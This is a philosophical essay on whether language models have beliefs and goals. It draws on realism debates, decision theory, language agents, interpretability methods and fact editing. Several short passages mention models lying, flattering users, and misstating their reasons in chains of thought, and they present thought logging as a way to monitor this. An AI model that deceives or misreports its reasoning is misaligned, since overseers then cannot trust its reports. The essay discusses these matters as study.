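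The conditional does seem to be enough for sorting claims, though. Write R for "electrons are real" and O for "electrons are observable". The policy allows belief in claims about electrons only if R and O are both true. Van Fraassen's conditional, "if R, then not O", is logically equivalent to "not both R and O". So she can believe that claims about electrons fail her test without deciding whether they fail because electrons are unobservable or because there are none. She still can't assert flatly that electrons are unobservable, which van Fraassen would presumably like to say. Muller repairs this by extending the policy so that, if a thing fails the conditions for being observable, she may believe that it is unobservable while staying neutral about whether it exists.

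Michael Friedman raised the related worry that a person who believes in a diamond seems to believe in atoms too, since physics says a diamond is a large collection of atoms. Muller answers that someone can believe the diamond is there without believing the physicists' account of what it consists of, because people can pick out a diamond by looking at it. Similarly, someone who accepts that a model has beliefs but denies that it has goals needs a way to pick out the beliefs without mentioning goals. They could pick out a belief as "the state that tracks the departure time on the ticket and changes the booking", but not as "the information the model uses to get what it wants", because what the model wants is a goal.

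### When a research method depends on a posit

A posit's role is easy to overlook when it affects how researchers treat their data but never appears in their conclusions. *Realism and Observation* (Dupre 2022) makes this argument about generative linguistics, the tradition that follows Noam Chomsky. These linguists try to describe a speaker's competence, meaning the mental rules that govern her language, and distinguish it from her performance, which is what she actually says. One of their rules is that an English statement needs a subject. "Am hungry" sounds wrong, while the Spanish "tengo hambre" (literally "have hunger") is fine. The rule also explains why English speakers say "it's raining" although "it" does not refer to anything, which the rule was not designed to explain. Spanish speakers can just say "llueve".

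But English speakers also say "found it" and "love you". Linguists could weaken the rule to allow for this, and the weaker rule would predict more of what people say. Instead, they mostly keep the simple rule and explain the exceptions as shortcuts that speakers take when it is obvious who they mean. They classify these shortcuts as performance and do not count them against the grammar. Dupre argues that linguists can sort the evidence this way only because they have a view about its hidden causes. They think the rules of Spanish account for "tengo hambre", while a general wish to be brief accounts for "found it". An antirealist wants to keep the method without believing in a language system, but Dupre argues that the method depends on that belief.

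Critics object that the distinction seems to let these linguists dismiss any counterexample. Dupre replies that someone still has to explain the dismissed sentences, for instance by appealing to memory or the speaker's intentions. If nobody can, the dismissal becomes doubtful.

This is a good answer to the critics, but it also gives antirealists a reply. If the grammar and the theories of memory and conversation must together account for everything people say, an antirealist can treat them all as a device for predicting speech, and competence as a convenient way of dividing up the task. Van Fraassen's notion of accepting a theory already includes a commitment to doing research in its terms. So Dupre has not ruled out antirealism about grammar, though an antirealist still has to explain why it is so useful to sort the data by a cause she does not believe in.

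Dupre expects the same pattern wherever scientists study one part of a larger system and can neither isolate that part nor hold the other parts fixed. Child psychology is an example. A child watches a doll put a toy in a box and leave, and then sees someone move the toy to a basket. Most three-year-olds say the doll will look for the toy in the basket, and most five-year-olds say the box. This seems to show that children learn at around four that other people can have false beliefs. But some psychologists think that younger children already understand this and fail the test because they misinterpret the question or can't keep track of the story. If so, the change in their answers is not evidence about when they acquire the idea of a false belief.

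People who test language models also set results aside. If a model books a taxi for the wrong day, an evaluator might disregard the result on the grounds that the model was trying to help and misread the calendar. An evaluator who rejects goals can't give that reason. She could say that the model misread the calendar and then booked in its usual way, as long as she has evidence that it has a usual way. She can get this evidence more easily than the linguist can, because researchers can alter one pattern of activations and leave the others unchanged.

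### Accepting beliefs without goals

We can use decision theory to work out how much an agent's choices reveal about its beliefs and how much about its desires. In the standard theory, probabilities represent the agent's beliefs about the state of the world, and utilities represent how much it wants each outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.3. Getting wet has a utility of −10 for the agent, and carrying an umbrella has a utility of −2 in any weather. The agent's expected utility is 0.3 × (−10) = −3 if it leaves the umbrella at home and −2 if it takes the umbrella, so it takes the umbrella.

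Now suppose that it gives rain a probability of 0.6 instead. Halve every cost in rain and multiply every cost in dry weather by 1.75. The expected costs do not change:

| Probability of rain | Action | Cost in rain | Cost in dry weather | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No umbrella | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | Umbrella | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | No umbrella | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.6 | Umbrella | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |

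The agent takes the umbrella under both descriptions. In the first, it thinks rain is unlikely. In the second, it thinks rain is likely, but it minds getting wet less and hates carrying an umbrella in the sun.

A bet doesn't show which description is correct, although it looks like a more direct test of what the agent believes. Suppose the agent can choose between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it stays dry. Under the first description, it prefers the prize for dry weather because it gives dry weather a probability of 0.7 and rain 0.3. Under the second, it gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.4, but the prize is worth half as much in rain and 1.75 times as much in dry weather. The bet on rain is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the bet on dry weather 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7, so the agent makes the same choice.

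This is true in general. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, and u(a, s) the utility of action a in that state. The expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ p(s) u(a, s)

where the sum runs over all the states. Take any other set of probabilities q(s), none of them zero, and define new utilities

u*(a, s) = [p(s) / q(s)] × u(a, s)

Multiplying each new utility by its new probability cancels q(s), so that

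Σ q(s) u*(a, s) = Σ p(s) u(a, s)

for every action. In the umbrella example, p(s)/q(s) is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for rain and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for dry weather. So choices can fix, at most, the product of probability and utility in each state, and they leave open how to divide it between the two. Collecting more choices does not help, because the equation holds for all possible actions.

A realist about beliefs alone therefore needs either evidence other than choices or a constraint on the utilities. The usual constraint is that an outcome has the same utility in every state. This rules out the second description, in which carrying an umbrella lowers utility by 1 in rain and by 3.5 in dry weather. With this constraint, suitable bets would reveal the agent's probabilities.

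However, the constraint is itself a claim about what the agent wants. If the agent wants nothing, the claim is not true of anything, and probabilities calculated from it are no more real than the utilities. A belief realist could try to replace the constraint with a fact about something else, for example that the developers rewarded correct answers equally in all conditions during training. She would then have to show that training left a matching pattern inside the model, which also requires evidence other than choices.

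The departure-time experiment is an example of such evidence. The researcher identifies a pattern of activations by its connection to the ticket, and she can see that the pattern follows the time printed there without knowing what the model wants. Calling the pattern a belief does involve desires, because part of what makes a state a belief is how it combines with desires to produce actions. To avoid positing desires, she needs something else that combines with the belief to produce actions, and a habit of booking taxis two hours ahead might be enough. If the belief also affects many other actions, she will need many habits, and at some point a single goal may be the simpler explanation.

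Someone who accepts that an agent has goals but denies that it has beliefs has the reverse problem. She could infer much about the agent's utilities from its choices if she knew the probabilities it relied on, but those probabilities are the beliefs she rejects.

### What talk about the rejected posit still means

A person who doesn't accept that a model has goals will probably still say that it wants the user to catch her flight. Van Fraassen's view of electrons is one way to make sense of this. He reads claims about electrons literally. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people can immerse themselves in a theory and use it to explain things without believing all of it. Someone who is neutral about whether the model has goals can likewise use goals to explain what it does.

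Someone who denies that the model has goals thinks it is literally false that the model wanted something, so she must explain what she means when she says it did. She might treat the claim as a useful fiction. Then "it booked the taxi because it believed the flight left at nine and wanted her to catch it" combines a literal claim about a belief with a fictional claim about a goal. The explanation as a whole is not literally true, even if every prediction she gets from it is right.

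She could also treat "wants her to catch it" as shorthand for a pattern in which the model does whatever it represents as getting her there on time. This makes the explanation literally true. But if the pattern includes finding another taxi when one cancels and a new route when a road closes, many philosophers would say she has described a goal. Unless she can say what a real goal would add, she and the realist disagree only about the word "goal".

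### Is there anything to settle?

Arthur Fine thinks that realists and antirealists both add something unnecessary to science. They use the same theories and results, then argue about what this amounts to. Fine's natural ontological attitude, proposed in 1984, is to accept well-supported scientific results the way people accept the evidence of their senses, and add nothing further. A follower of Fine would not add that electrons "really" exist, or that talk of them is only a tool. For language models, "goals are only a convenient way of speaking" would be an unnecessary addition of this sort.

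Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* recommends a similar attitude to whether a language model says anything when it produces the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". Followers of Paul Grice think a speaker must intend her audience to recognise what she intends. Other philosophers require causal links between words and things. Leighton would start from the fact, accepted by all sides, that people rely on the sentence, draw conclusions from it and correct it when it is wrong, and would add further requirements only when they help to answer a particular question. That is reasonable advice about language, but Leighton also counts it as common ground that models have no beliefs or intentions, which many philosophers dispute.

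Fine's attitude works best when scientists agree, as they do about electrons. Researchers do not yet agree about the goals of models, and they disagree partly about what a model will do when something blocks its usual route to an outcome. Fine's followers would have to wait for research on that question or join in. They might well come to accept that models have beliefs but not that they have goals, for ordinary scientific reasons and without a philosophical theory of which posits to accept.

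Magnus and Callender, who want philosophers to argue about one theory at a time, call general arguments about science "wholesale" and arguments about particular results "retail". Jamin Asay defends a similar approach that takes the sciences one by one. A localist, who judges each case on its own evidence, can do without a rule that covers the ether, caloric and language models. But she still needs a consistent standard within a single case, because the beliefs and goals posited in a model belong to the same theory about the same network, and much of the evidence for them comes from the same experiments. She also has to accept that a retail argument is only as strong as the science behind it. Dupre concedes that, for this reason, the case for realism is weaker in linguistics than in particle physics, and research on the internals of language models is younger than either.

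A different challenge comes from philosophers who treat realism as a stance, a set of values and commitments that people may adopt or decline. Van Fraassen and Chakravartty both think that rational people can differ over whether to adopt it. Pils (2025), in *Meta-Stance Choice in the Scientific Realism Debate*, connects their view to William James, who pointed out that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims, since a person could believe many truths by believing everything or avoid all errors by believing nothing. Realists put more weight on gaining truths, antirealists on avoiding errors, and selective realists are in between.

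A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose believing a truth is worth T, believing a falsehood costs F, and withholding belief is worth nothing. Then believing a claim with probability p is worthwhile if pT is greater than (1 − p)F, which means that

p > F / (T + F)

Three people can accept different posits without any of them making a mistake about the evidence. If all three agree that a model is 90% likely to have a certain belief and 60% likely to have a certain goal, what they accept depends on how bad they think errors are. The first thinks an error is as bad as a truth is good, so her threshold for acceptance is 0.5 and she accepts both. The second thinks an error is four times as bad as a truth is good, so her threshold is 0.8. She accepts the belief and stays neutral about the goal, which she would deny only if its probability were below 0.2. The third thinks an error is nineteen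 times as bad, so her threshold is 0.95 and she stays neutral about both.

If this is right, some disagreements about models will remain even when people agree about all the experiments. This does not make every combination of verdicts acceptable. Van Fraassen holds that rationality permits anything that is not inconsistent or incoherent, so even he would object to someone who used one threshold for beliefs and another for goals without saying so.

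Pils also argues that explanatory power is not an additional reason to believe something. Suppose a particle would explain a great deal if it existed, but the evidence makes it slightly more likely that it doesn't. Once a person has considered all the evidence about whether the particle exists, how much it would explain doesn't make it any more likely. If good explanations tend to be true, explanatory power can be part of that evidence, but she should count it only once. The same applies to a goal that would neatly explain many of a model's actions.

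People can have practical reasons to take a posit seriously without believing in it. Safety researchers who think a model is 60% likely to have a dangerous goal should take precautions, even if 60% is not enough for them to believe that it does.

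## The case for accepting both beliefs and goals

Someone who accepts that a model has both beliefs and goals does not have to justify treating them differently, but does need an argument that establishes both. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument that human beings have both.

### Fodor's argument from success

Fodor's intentional realism is the view that beliefs and desires are real inner states that are about things and that cause behaviour. ("Intentional" here means "about something", not "on purpose".) In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he imagines a stranger phoning him in New York from Arizona to invite him to give a lecture. Fodor says he will be on the three o'clock flight, and days later they meet at the airport. The stranger predicted this by assuming that Fodor wanted to give the lecture and believed the flight would get him there. Nobody could have predicted it from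 the physics of their bodies. Fodor thinks that a theory this successful is probably true, which is the no-miracles argument applied to everyday psychology.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, take from Fodor three conditions that inner states must meet to count as beliefs and desires:

1. They have content, so that they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied.
2. They have causal powers.
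3. The generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them.

Representationalism also explains how the content of a state can affect what the state causes. Suppose a computer holds the sentences "if the flight leaves at nine, order a taxi for seven" and "the flight leaves at nine". A simple program can match the repeated string of letters and write "order a taxi for seven". The machine reacts only to the shapes of the symbols, but its conclusion follows from what they mean. Fodor thought brains work similarly, using sentences in an inner code he called the language of thought. Someone who says only that people behave as if they had beliefs can make the same predictions, but can explain less about why they come true.

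The argument from success is weaker for language models. A network trained to predict text written by people with beliefs and desires will tend to produce text that fits everyday psychology, whether or not the network has beliefs and desires itself. So a representationalist has to look at what produces the behaviour, which is easy in some AI systems.

### Language agents

A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that keeps the system's observations, goals and plans in text files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues built in 2023, where GPT-3.5 ran every resident. The starting description of one resident gave her the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Her program repeated a loop:

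1. It wrote what she observed, in English sentences, into a file called the memory stream.
2. Because the stream was long, it had the model score her memories for importance and pick out the relevant ones.
3. It asked the model for general conclusions about her values and relationships, and added these to the stream.
4. It gave the model her goal and the selected memories, and the model wrote a plan for the day.
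5. She acted on the plan, revising it when something unexpected happened, and her new observations went into the stream.

She went round the village inviting people and asking what they would like to do at the party, and she worked their answers into her plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that she believes something when her memory stream contains a sentence saying so, and desires it when the stream contains a sentence of the form "You desire that P". These sentences have content, they affect what she does, and people can predict her behaviour by reasoning about them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that she meets Fodor's conditions, with English as her language of thought.

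They then check the other main theories:

| Theory | What it requires for beliefs and desires | Does a language agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Tendencies to act, and to form other mental states, as a believer and desirer would | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as rational given those beliefs and desires | Yes |
| Representationalism | Inner representations with the right content and causal powers | Yes |
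| Functionalism based on everyday psychology | States that play the roles common sense gives to belief and desire | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | The same tendencies, plus tendencies to have conscious experiences | A borderline case at least |
| Hedonic theory (desire only) | A tendency to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to be so | Probably not, if it cannot be conscious |
| Psychofunctionalism | States that play the roles found by the science of human cognition | Perhaps not |

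This agreement lets someone accept the conclusion without deciding which of the first four theories is right. But it is less impressive than the number of theories suggests. The program gives the files the roles that common sense assigns to belief and desire, so theories based on common sense were always likely to support the conclusion. The theories that disagree require something the design did not copy, such as feelings or the workings of a human brain. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that people could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether the aliens were conscious. That is a good reason to doubt the theories that require consciousness, but it doesn't show that the sentences in the file function as desires.

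### From the agent to the model

In Smallville, a researcher can open the memory stream, find the sentence about the party and delete it. A bare language model has no such file, so she would have to find the matching pattern among its weights and activations, which are unlabeled. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a language model cannot form memories or carry out long-term plans by itself, and they find it unclear whether its desires are stable enough for it to count as an agent.

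The taxi assistant is somewhere in between. The user's request stays in the conversation and guides each step, much as the party sentence does. But the request is a record of what the user wants, and the original question was whether the model wants it too.

A further difficulty is whose beliefs and goals these are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not want their argument to imply that characters in a novel have beliefs, even if the author carefully works out what each would do. They therefore suggest that a thing has no mental states of its own if everything it does is explained by way of someone else's thoughts about its behaviour, as with a marionette. But the Smallville program prompts GPT-3.5 to say what each resident should do next. If GPT-3.5 has beliefs about how a party planner would behave, the party planner looks like a marionette. If it has no such beliefs, the party planner passes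 the test, but only because the model lacks them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the model is part of the agent, as a cortex is part of a person, but the comparison is strained when one network runs the whole village. Someone who wants to accept beliefs and goals in both the agent and the model has to explain how they fit together.

### Starting from conversation

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans, though they stay neutral about consciousness. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes their book as an exception because it defends attributing mental states to language models so broadly. Cappelen and Dever start from what users observe and do not rely on memory files or any theory of belief. In their taxi example, a user asks when her flight leaves, and the model understands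 the question and tells her.

They then argue from one mental state to another. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and it believes what it knows. Answering is also an action. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything with an intention has the goal of carrying it out. Something that can choose actions to reach its goals can reason.

Cappelen and Dever treat these connections as evidence, and they take no position on whether belief or action consists in anything further. They compare the inference to suspecting Jones of murder after finding him standing over a corpse with a knife. The bare possibility that he is innocent is no reason to stop suspecting him. They reply in the same way to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following rules. They say the thought experiment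 shows at most that good answers can mislead, and that a critic would have to identify what the room lacks and then show that language models lack it too.

They also discuss an "atomist", who agrees that a model answers questions but refuses to infer that it knows anything. They point out that teachers use tests to find out what students know, so the atomist needs a reason for treating models differently. A selective realist may have such a reason for goals. Children want things long before they can answer questions about flights, whereas a language model learns to produce answers by predicting text. So the inference from answers to goals could work for people but not for models, even if the inference from answers to knowledge works for both.

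To answer doubts about the starting observation, Cappelen and Dever argue that people are excellent at detecting minds, with a success rate they would put at well over 99%. They say that even ELIZA, an early chatbot that gave canned replies, fooled people only briefly, if at all. But most of that record comes from easy cases, such as people and refrigerators, so it is weak evidence of accuracy in hard cases. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that anthropomorphising assumptions affect how people judge chatbots.

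Cappelen and Dever also try to explain where a model's aims come from. A heart has the aim of pumping blood because evolution kept hearts that did so, and a juicer has its aim because someone designed it. Training resembles evolution because it keeps the weights that score well and alters those that score badly. They argue that ChatGPT came to aim at truth in this way, by learning from text whose writers were mostly trying to say true things.

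This could explain how a model comes to have an aim, but it does not show which aim it has. The philosopher Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, thinks that the standard for a language model's output is plausibility, not truth, and the same training could have produced a model that aimed at either. Likewise, training that rewarded good taxi bookings would have favoured both a model that aimed to get users to their flights and one that aimed at high ratings. Cappelen and Dever answer Borg that people also make things up and still aim at truth. This is a fair reply to the claim that errors rule out aiming at truth, but it does not show whether a model aims at truth or at plausibility.

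Another of their examples is better evidence. They say that when ChatGPT is given a chess position and asked to choose whether to play to win or to lose, it can choose and then play accordingly. A fixed habit of play would not explain why the same position leads to different moves. However, the choice is then written in the conversation, so this example has the same difficulty as the sentence about the party.

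### Which marks of desire do models have?

Cappelen and Dever take a list of eight marks of desire from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. No single mark is necessary, and a state counts as a desire if it has enough of them. They argue in detail only about pleasure and expect similar replies to work for several of the others. Going through the marks one at a time gives a more mixed result:

| Mark of desiring something | Do language models or agents plausibly have it? |
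|---|---|
| Acting in ways one believes will bring it about | Yes. The Smallville resident organises her party. |
| Pleasure when it seems to be so, displeasure when it does not | Doubtful |
| Believing that it is good | Perhaps, if models have beliefs. They readily call outcomes good. |
| Attending to reasons to have it | Yes, in agents that select memories relevant to a goal |
| Tending to desire what is good | Partly. Developers train assistants to be helpful. |
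| Tending to desire what one needs to survive and reproduce | No clear counterpart, since models have no ancestors and do not reproduce |
| Desiring pleasure and avoiding pain | Doubtful, for the same reason as pleasure |
| Noticing information about whether it is so | Yes, in Smallville, where agents consult their goals when deciding what to attend to |

Models most clearly meet the marks that concern control of action and attention, and most clearly fail those that concern feeling and survival. The marks of control are the important ones for someone who only wants to know whether an outcome guides what a system does. But Schroeder's list doesn't specify how many marks are enough, so a critic who gives more weight to feeling could reach the opposite conclusion from the same table.

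Cappelen and Dever have three replies to the objection about pleasure. First, people can want something without enjoying it, like a runner who wants to finish another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in finishing. Second, pleasure may just be a state that motivates action, which a model could have without any sensation. Third, if desire requires pleasure, and there is good evidence that models have desires, then there is evidence that models have pleasure too. They defend this third reply with another murder case. If the killer must have owned a gun, and Smith has signed a confession, it is reasonable to conclude that Smith owned a gun. But this works only if the confession is stronger than the evidence that he had no gun. Someone who already doubts that models have desires will not accept that there is comparable evidence for those desires. The runner example is a better reply because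 it does not assume that models want anything.

### Logging a model's thoughts

Cappelen and Dever doubt that research on a model's internals can reveal its mental states. If neurons forming the shape of Argentina fired whenever someone thought about Aristotle, nobody would conclude that she was thinking about Argentina. Similarly, when researchers call part of a network a "dog snout detector", the label is their own, and it is correct only if something about the network makes it so. Cappelen and Dever allow that findings about internals could help when combined with a philosophical theory of content.

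They also suggest, as a simplified account of one way models form beliefs, that ChatGPT believes something because it is disposed to say it. This would make lying hard to describe, because a model that believes the flight leaves at six but is disposed to say "nine" would seem to believe that it leaves at nine. Detecting the lie requires identifying the model's beliefs separately from what it says.

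Chalmers proposes to do this through what he calls propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system's mechanisms in terms of its attitudes to propositions. Finding active concepts is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

The long-term aim is thought logging, in which a second system takes the facts about a model's computation and environment and lists its attitudes over time. Chalmers gives a short example for a chess program, with entries for its goal of winning, its 0.8 confidence that a certain move will win, the resulting goal of making that move, and the move itself. A similar log for the taxi assistant might look like this:

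| Entry | Confidence | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | | The user catches her flight. |
| Judgement | 0.95 | The flight leaves at nine. |
| Judgement | 0.8 | If a taxi comes at seven, she will catch it. |
| Goal | | A taxi comes at seven. |
| Action | | Order a taxi for seven. |

A fuller log would link each entry to the reasons for it and to the mechanism that produced it. Even this log could not list every attitude, because a system that believes the flight leaves at nine arguably also believes that the flight leaves at nine or the Moon is made of cheese, and there are endless beliefs of this kind. Chalmers suggests logging only active or important attitudes.

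The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined working out the beliefs and desires of a man named Karl from all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had used only facts about behaviour. The difference matters because, as the umbrella example showed, an interpreter cannot separate beliefs from desires by looking at choices alone. Lewis's interpreter could also use what happens inside Karl, and researchers have nearly all of the same kind of information about an AI system.

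In January 2025, Chalmers judged that no existing method could produce such a log. Causal tracing is used to find where a network stores a fact. Researchers scramble a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it stops completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restore activations layer by layer to see which ones bring the answer back. They can then edit the layer they found to make the model say the tower is in Rome and advise visitors to fly there. But when asked about a tower in Rome, the edited model doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower. The method also handles only one fact at a time.

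Probes have a similar limit. Researchers usually have to train one for each proposition, but a log has to include thoughts that nobody expected. More recent probes can combine a name with a country to report where someone lives, but only within a small set of categories prepared in advance.

Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended because they produce features without a list of what to look for. But these features are mostly concepts, and a log of "taxi", "seven" and "flight" would not show how the concepts fit together or whether the model had a goal. Just under half of the features in the study of Claude 3 Sonnet seemed interpretable, and Claude itself interpreted them. A feature can also track what a model is doing without being a thought about it. One feature was active when the model flattered users, but a model can flatter users without having the concept of flattery, let alone the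 goal of flattering anyone.

Chains of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before answering, come closest to a log in form. They are already in sentences and can mention goals and probabilities. But Chalmers cites work by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models often misstate the reasons for their answers. Chains of thought also leave things out, and they are little help with models that do not produce them.

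Thought logging is therefore a research programme and not yet evidence that models have beliefs and goals. Chalmers expects some version of both to remain useful. But his notion of an attitude is broad enough to include thermostats, so a working log would not by itself show that a model has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

### Does a stored goal work as a goal?

Part of the log already exists in a language agent, because the program keeps the agent's goals in a file. Bradley (2025) argues against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents raise doubts about whether they have beliefs and desires.

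A shopping list shows why the architecture might matter. "Buy milk" has content and causes a shopper to pick up milk, but the list doesn't want milk. It works because the shopper wants to follow it. Likewise, "You desire that there be a party" affects the Smallville resident only because GPT-3.5 reads it and writes a suitable plan. The list meets Fodor's first two conditions without being a desire, so the case for desires depends on the third, that everyday psychology is largely true of the state.

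The word "desire" in the file does not establish what the agent wants. Suppose a programmer made the system store the opposite of every goal and reverse it again before the model read it. The file would say "avoid having a party", and the agent would organise one. A representationalist can accept this and say that the content of the sentence depends on how the whole system uses it. But then researchers have to study how the model uses the file, as well as read it, to find out the agent's goals.

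They could test whether the sentence behaves as everyday psychology says a desire should. If the café closes, the resident should look for another place. If she learns that she needs music, she should look for some, and after the party she should stop sending invitations. Her behaviour in Smallville fits some of this, since she adjusted her plans based on what people told her.

Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, adds a requirement of coherence. Interpretationists attribute only beliefs and goals that make sense of the behaviour as a whole, which guarantees some coherence. Representationalism lacks this guarantee, since a language agent's file could contain both "hold a party on the fourteenth" and "spend the fourteenth alone" with nothing to reconcile them. Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent, so a realist account of agency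 should require some coherence too. The language model might detect the conflict when it plans the day. If it instead followed whichever sentence the program retrieved, it would be hard to say that the agent wanted either outcome.

### Can one argument support both?

On some theories, anything that has either beliefs or desires must have both. Robert Stalnaker, a dispositionalist, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. On his view, good evidence for one is therefore evidence for the other.

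Cappelen and Dever argue from knowledge to belief and from action to goals, and the two arguments share only the observation that the model answers questions. *Are language models rational?* (2024) uses only the argument from knowledge. Models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and to know something is to believe it, so models seem to have beliefs. The paper then asks whether a model's internal states really are beliefs, but the argument from knowledge doesn't depend on what the model wants. A selective realist can therefore accept that argument and still deny that producing an answer is an action in the sense that requires a goal.

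The case for accepting both beliefs and goals is strongest for language agents, because researchers can separately edit the sentences that record each. They could edit the memory stream so that the party is at the library instead of the café, and see whether the resident sends people to the library. Then they could restore the café and replace the party with a poetry reading. If her plans changed to match each edit, there would be separate evidence for the belief and the goal. For a bare model, the departure-time experiment is the equivalent of the first edit. The equivalent of the second would require finding a pattern that represents the outcome the model is aiming at, changing it, and seeing the model pursue a different outcome by new means.

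## The case for rejecting both beliefs and goals

Researchers can edit a belief or a goal on its own only if it is separate from everything else in the network. Some philosophers argue that many networks have no such separate beliefs or goals, and that a mind built like these networks would have neither beliefs nor desires. Others argue that people can explain everything a model does without mentioning beliefs or goals. Fictionalists would still talk about beliefs and goals, but only as a useful pretence.

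### Beliefs that share the same weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, start from three assumptions that everyday psychology makes about beliefs: they have meanings, they cause behaviour and other beliefs, and they are functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain or lose one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues call these three assumptions together propositional modularity.

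Discreteness also matters when people explain what someone did. Suppose the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying, and according to everyday psychology, there is a fact about which one he used. Similarly, Alice may want both to send some email and to see her research assistant, but go to the office because of only one of these desires.

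Ramsey and colleagues then built a small network that seems to have no such states. Network A had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They encoded each sentence as 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111 and "cats have fur" was 11001100 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones, and stopped when its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

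A network of this shape has an adjustable number for each of its 68 connections and another, called a bias, for each of its five hidden and output units. Together, these 73 numbers store all sixteen sentences. Any one answer depends on many of the numbers, each of which also affects many other answers, so nobody can point to the part that stores "dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether that piece of information played a role on a particular occasion.

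They trained Network B on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new sentence. They also could not find anything common to the two networks' weights that amounted to storing "dogs have fur". Everyday psychology, in contrast, treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in that respect.

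The whole argument is:

1. If there are beliefs, they are discrete, meaningful states that cause behaviour.
2. Networks like Network A have no such states.
3. So if human memory works like Network A, people have no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues defend only this conditional conclusion, which they extend to desires and all other propositional attitudes. They take no position on whether human memory works this way. They also admit that it is a judgment call whether a new theory eliminates the old theory's posits or merely corrects them.

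Comparing people to a network relies on a hypothesis about the brain, but a language model certainly is a network. The open question is whether it stores information the way Network A did.

### Does a belief need a place of its own?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, grants that many networks have no separate part for each proposition, but argues that a representation spread over many units can still have effects. She compares this to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a distinct cause of the disease although its chemical structure may have no special significance in biochemistry. Beliefs could likewise be distinct in psychology without being distinct in a description of the weights. Egan also cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

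Egan is right that the inference fails. But Ramsey and colleagues could still ask what makes it true that Clouseau used his belief about the hotel and not the one about the train. If nothing in him would differ between the two cases, there is no fact about which belief he used. So a belief can be spread out, as long as changing it has effects that changing other beliefs would not have.

Researchers could test this with the taxi assistant. Suppose the ticket and a reminder from the airline both list the time as nine o'clock. A researcher changes the activations that carry the time from the ticket, then restores them and changes those that carry the time from the reminder. If only the first change alters the taxi's pickup time, the model was relying on the ticket. Which of the two the model relied on is the kind of question that Ramsey and colleagues thought had no clear meaning for a network.

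Ramsey and colleagues rejected the idea that patterns of activation are beliefs, because such patterns don't last, whereas people keep standing beliefs for years. The objection is fair, but some beliefs, such as the belief that a flight leaves at nine, need only last as long as the conversation. As for standing beliefs, they conceded that a network's weights might contain a hidden discrete code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but in 1990 they saw no reason to expect one.

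### Editing single facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, reported something like such a code. Using causal tracing, the method from the Eiffel Tower example, they found that certain middle layers were decisive for recalling a fact while the model processed the name of its subject. They then changed single facts with a method called ROME. If W is the grid of weights in one part of a layer, ROME replaces it with

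W′ = W + u vᵀ

where u and v are lists of numbers. When a pattern of activations x reaches this part of the layer, the edit changes the output by u × (v · x). The number v · x measures how well x matches v. ROME chooses v so that this number is large for the pattern that "Eiffel Tower" produces and small for most other patterns. The edit can therefore alter every weight in the grid and still leave most other facts alone, which is the possibility that Egan described.

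According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), researchers now judge an edit to a model by whether it changes only the intended fact, alters only a small part of the network, persists when someone rephrases the question, and otherwise leaves the model working as well as before. Changing only one fact is close to what Ramsey and colleagues meant by discreteness. If Egan is right, everyday psychology never required the change to affect only a small part of the network.

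Successfully editing a fact in a model doesn't show that the model had stored the old fact separately. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the success of an edit is essentially unrelated to where causal tracing locates the fact. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that edits distributed over different parts of a model can work about as well as concentrated ones. Researchers may be adding a new, separate fact that overrides whatever the model had before.

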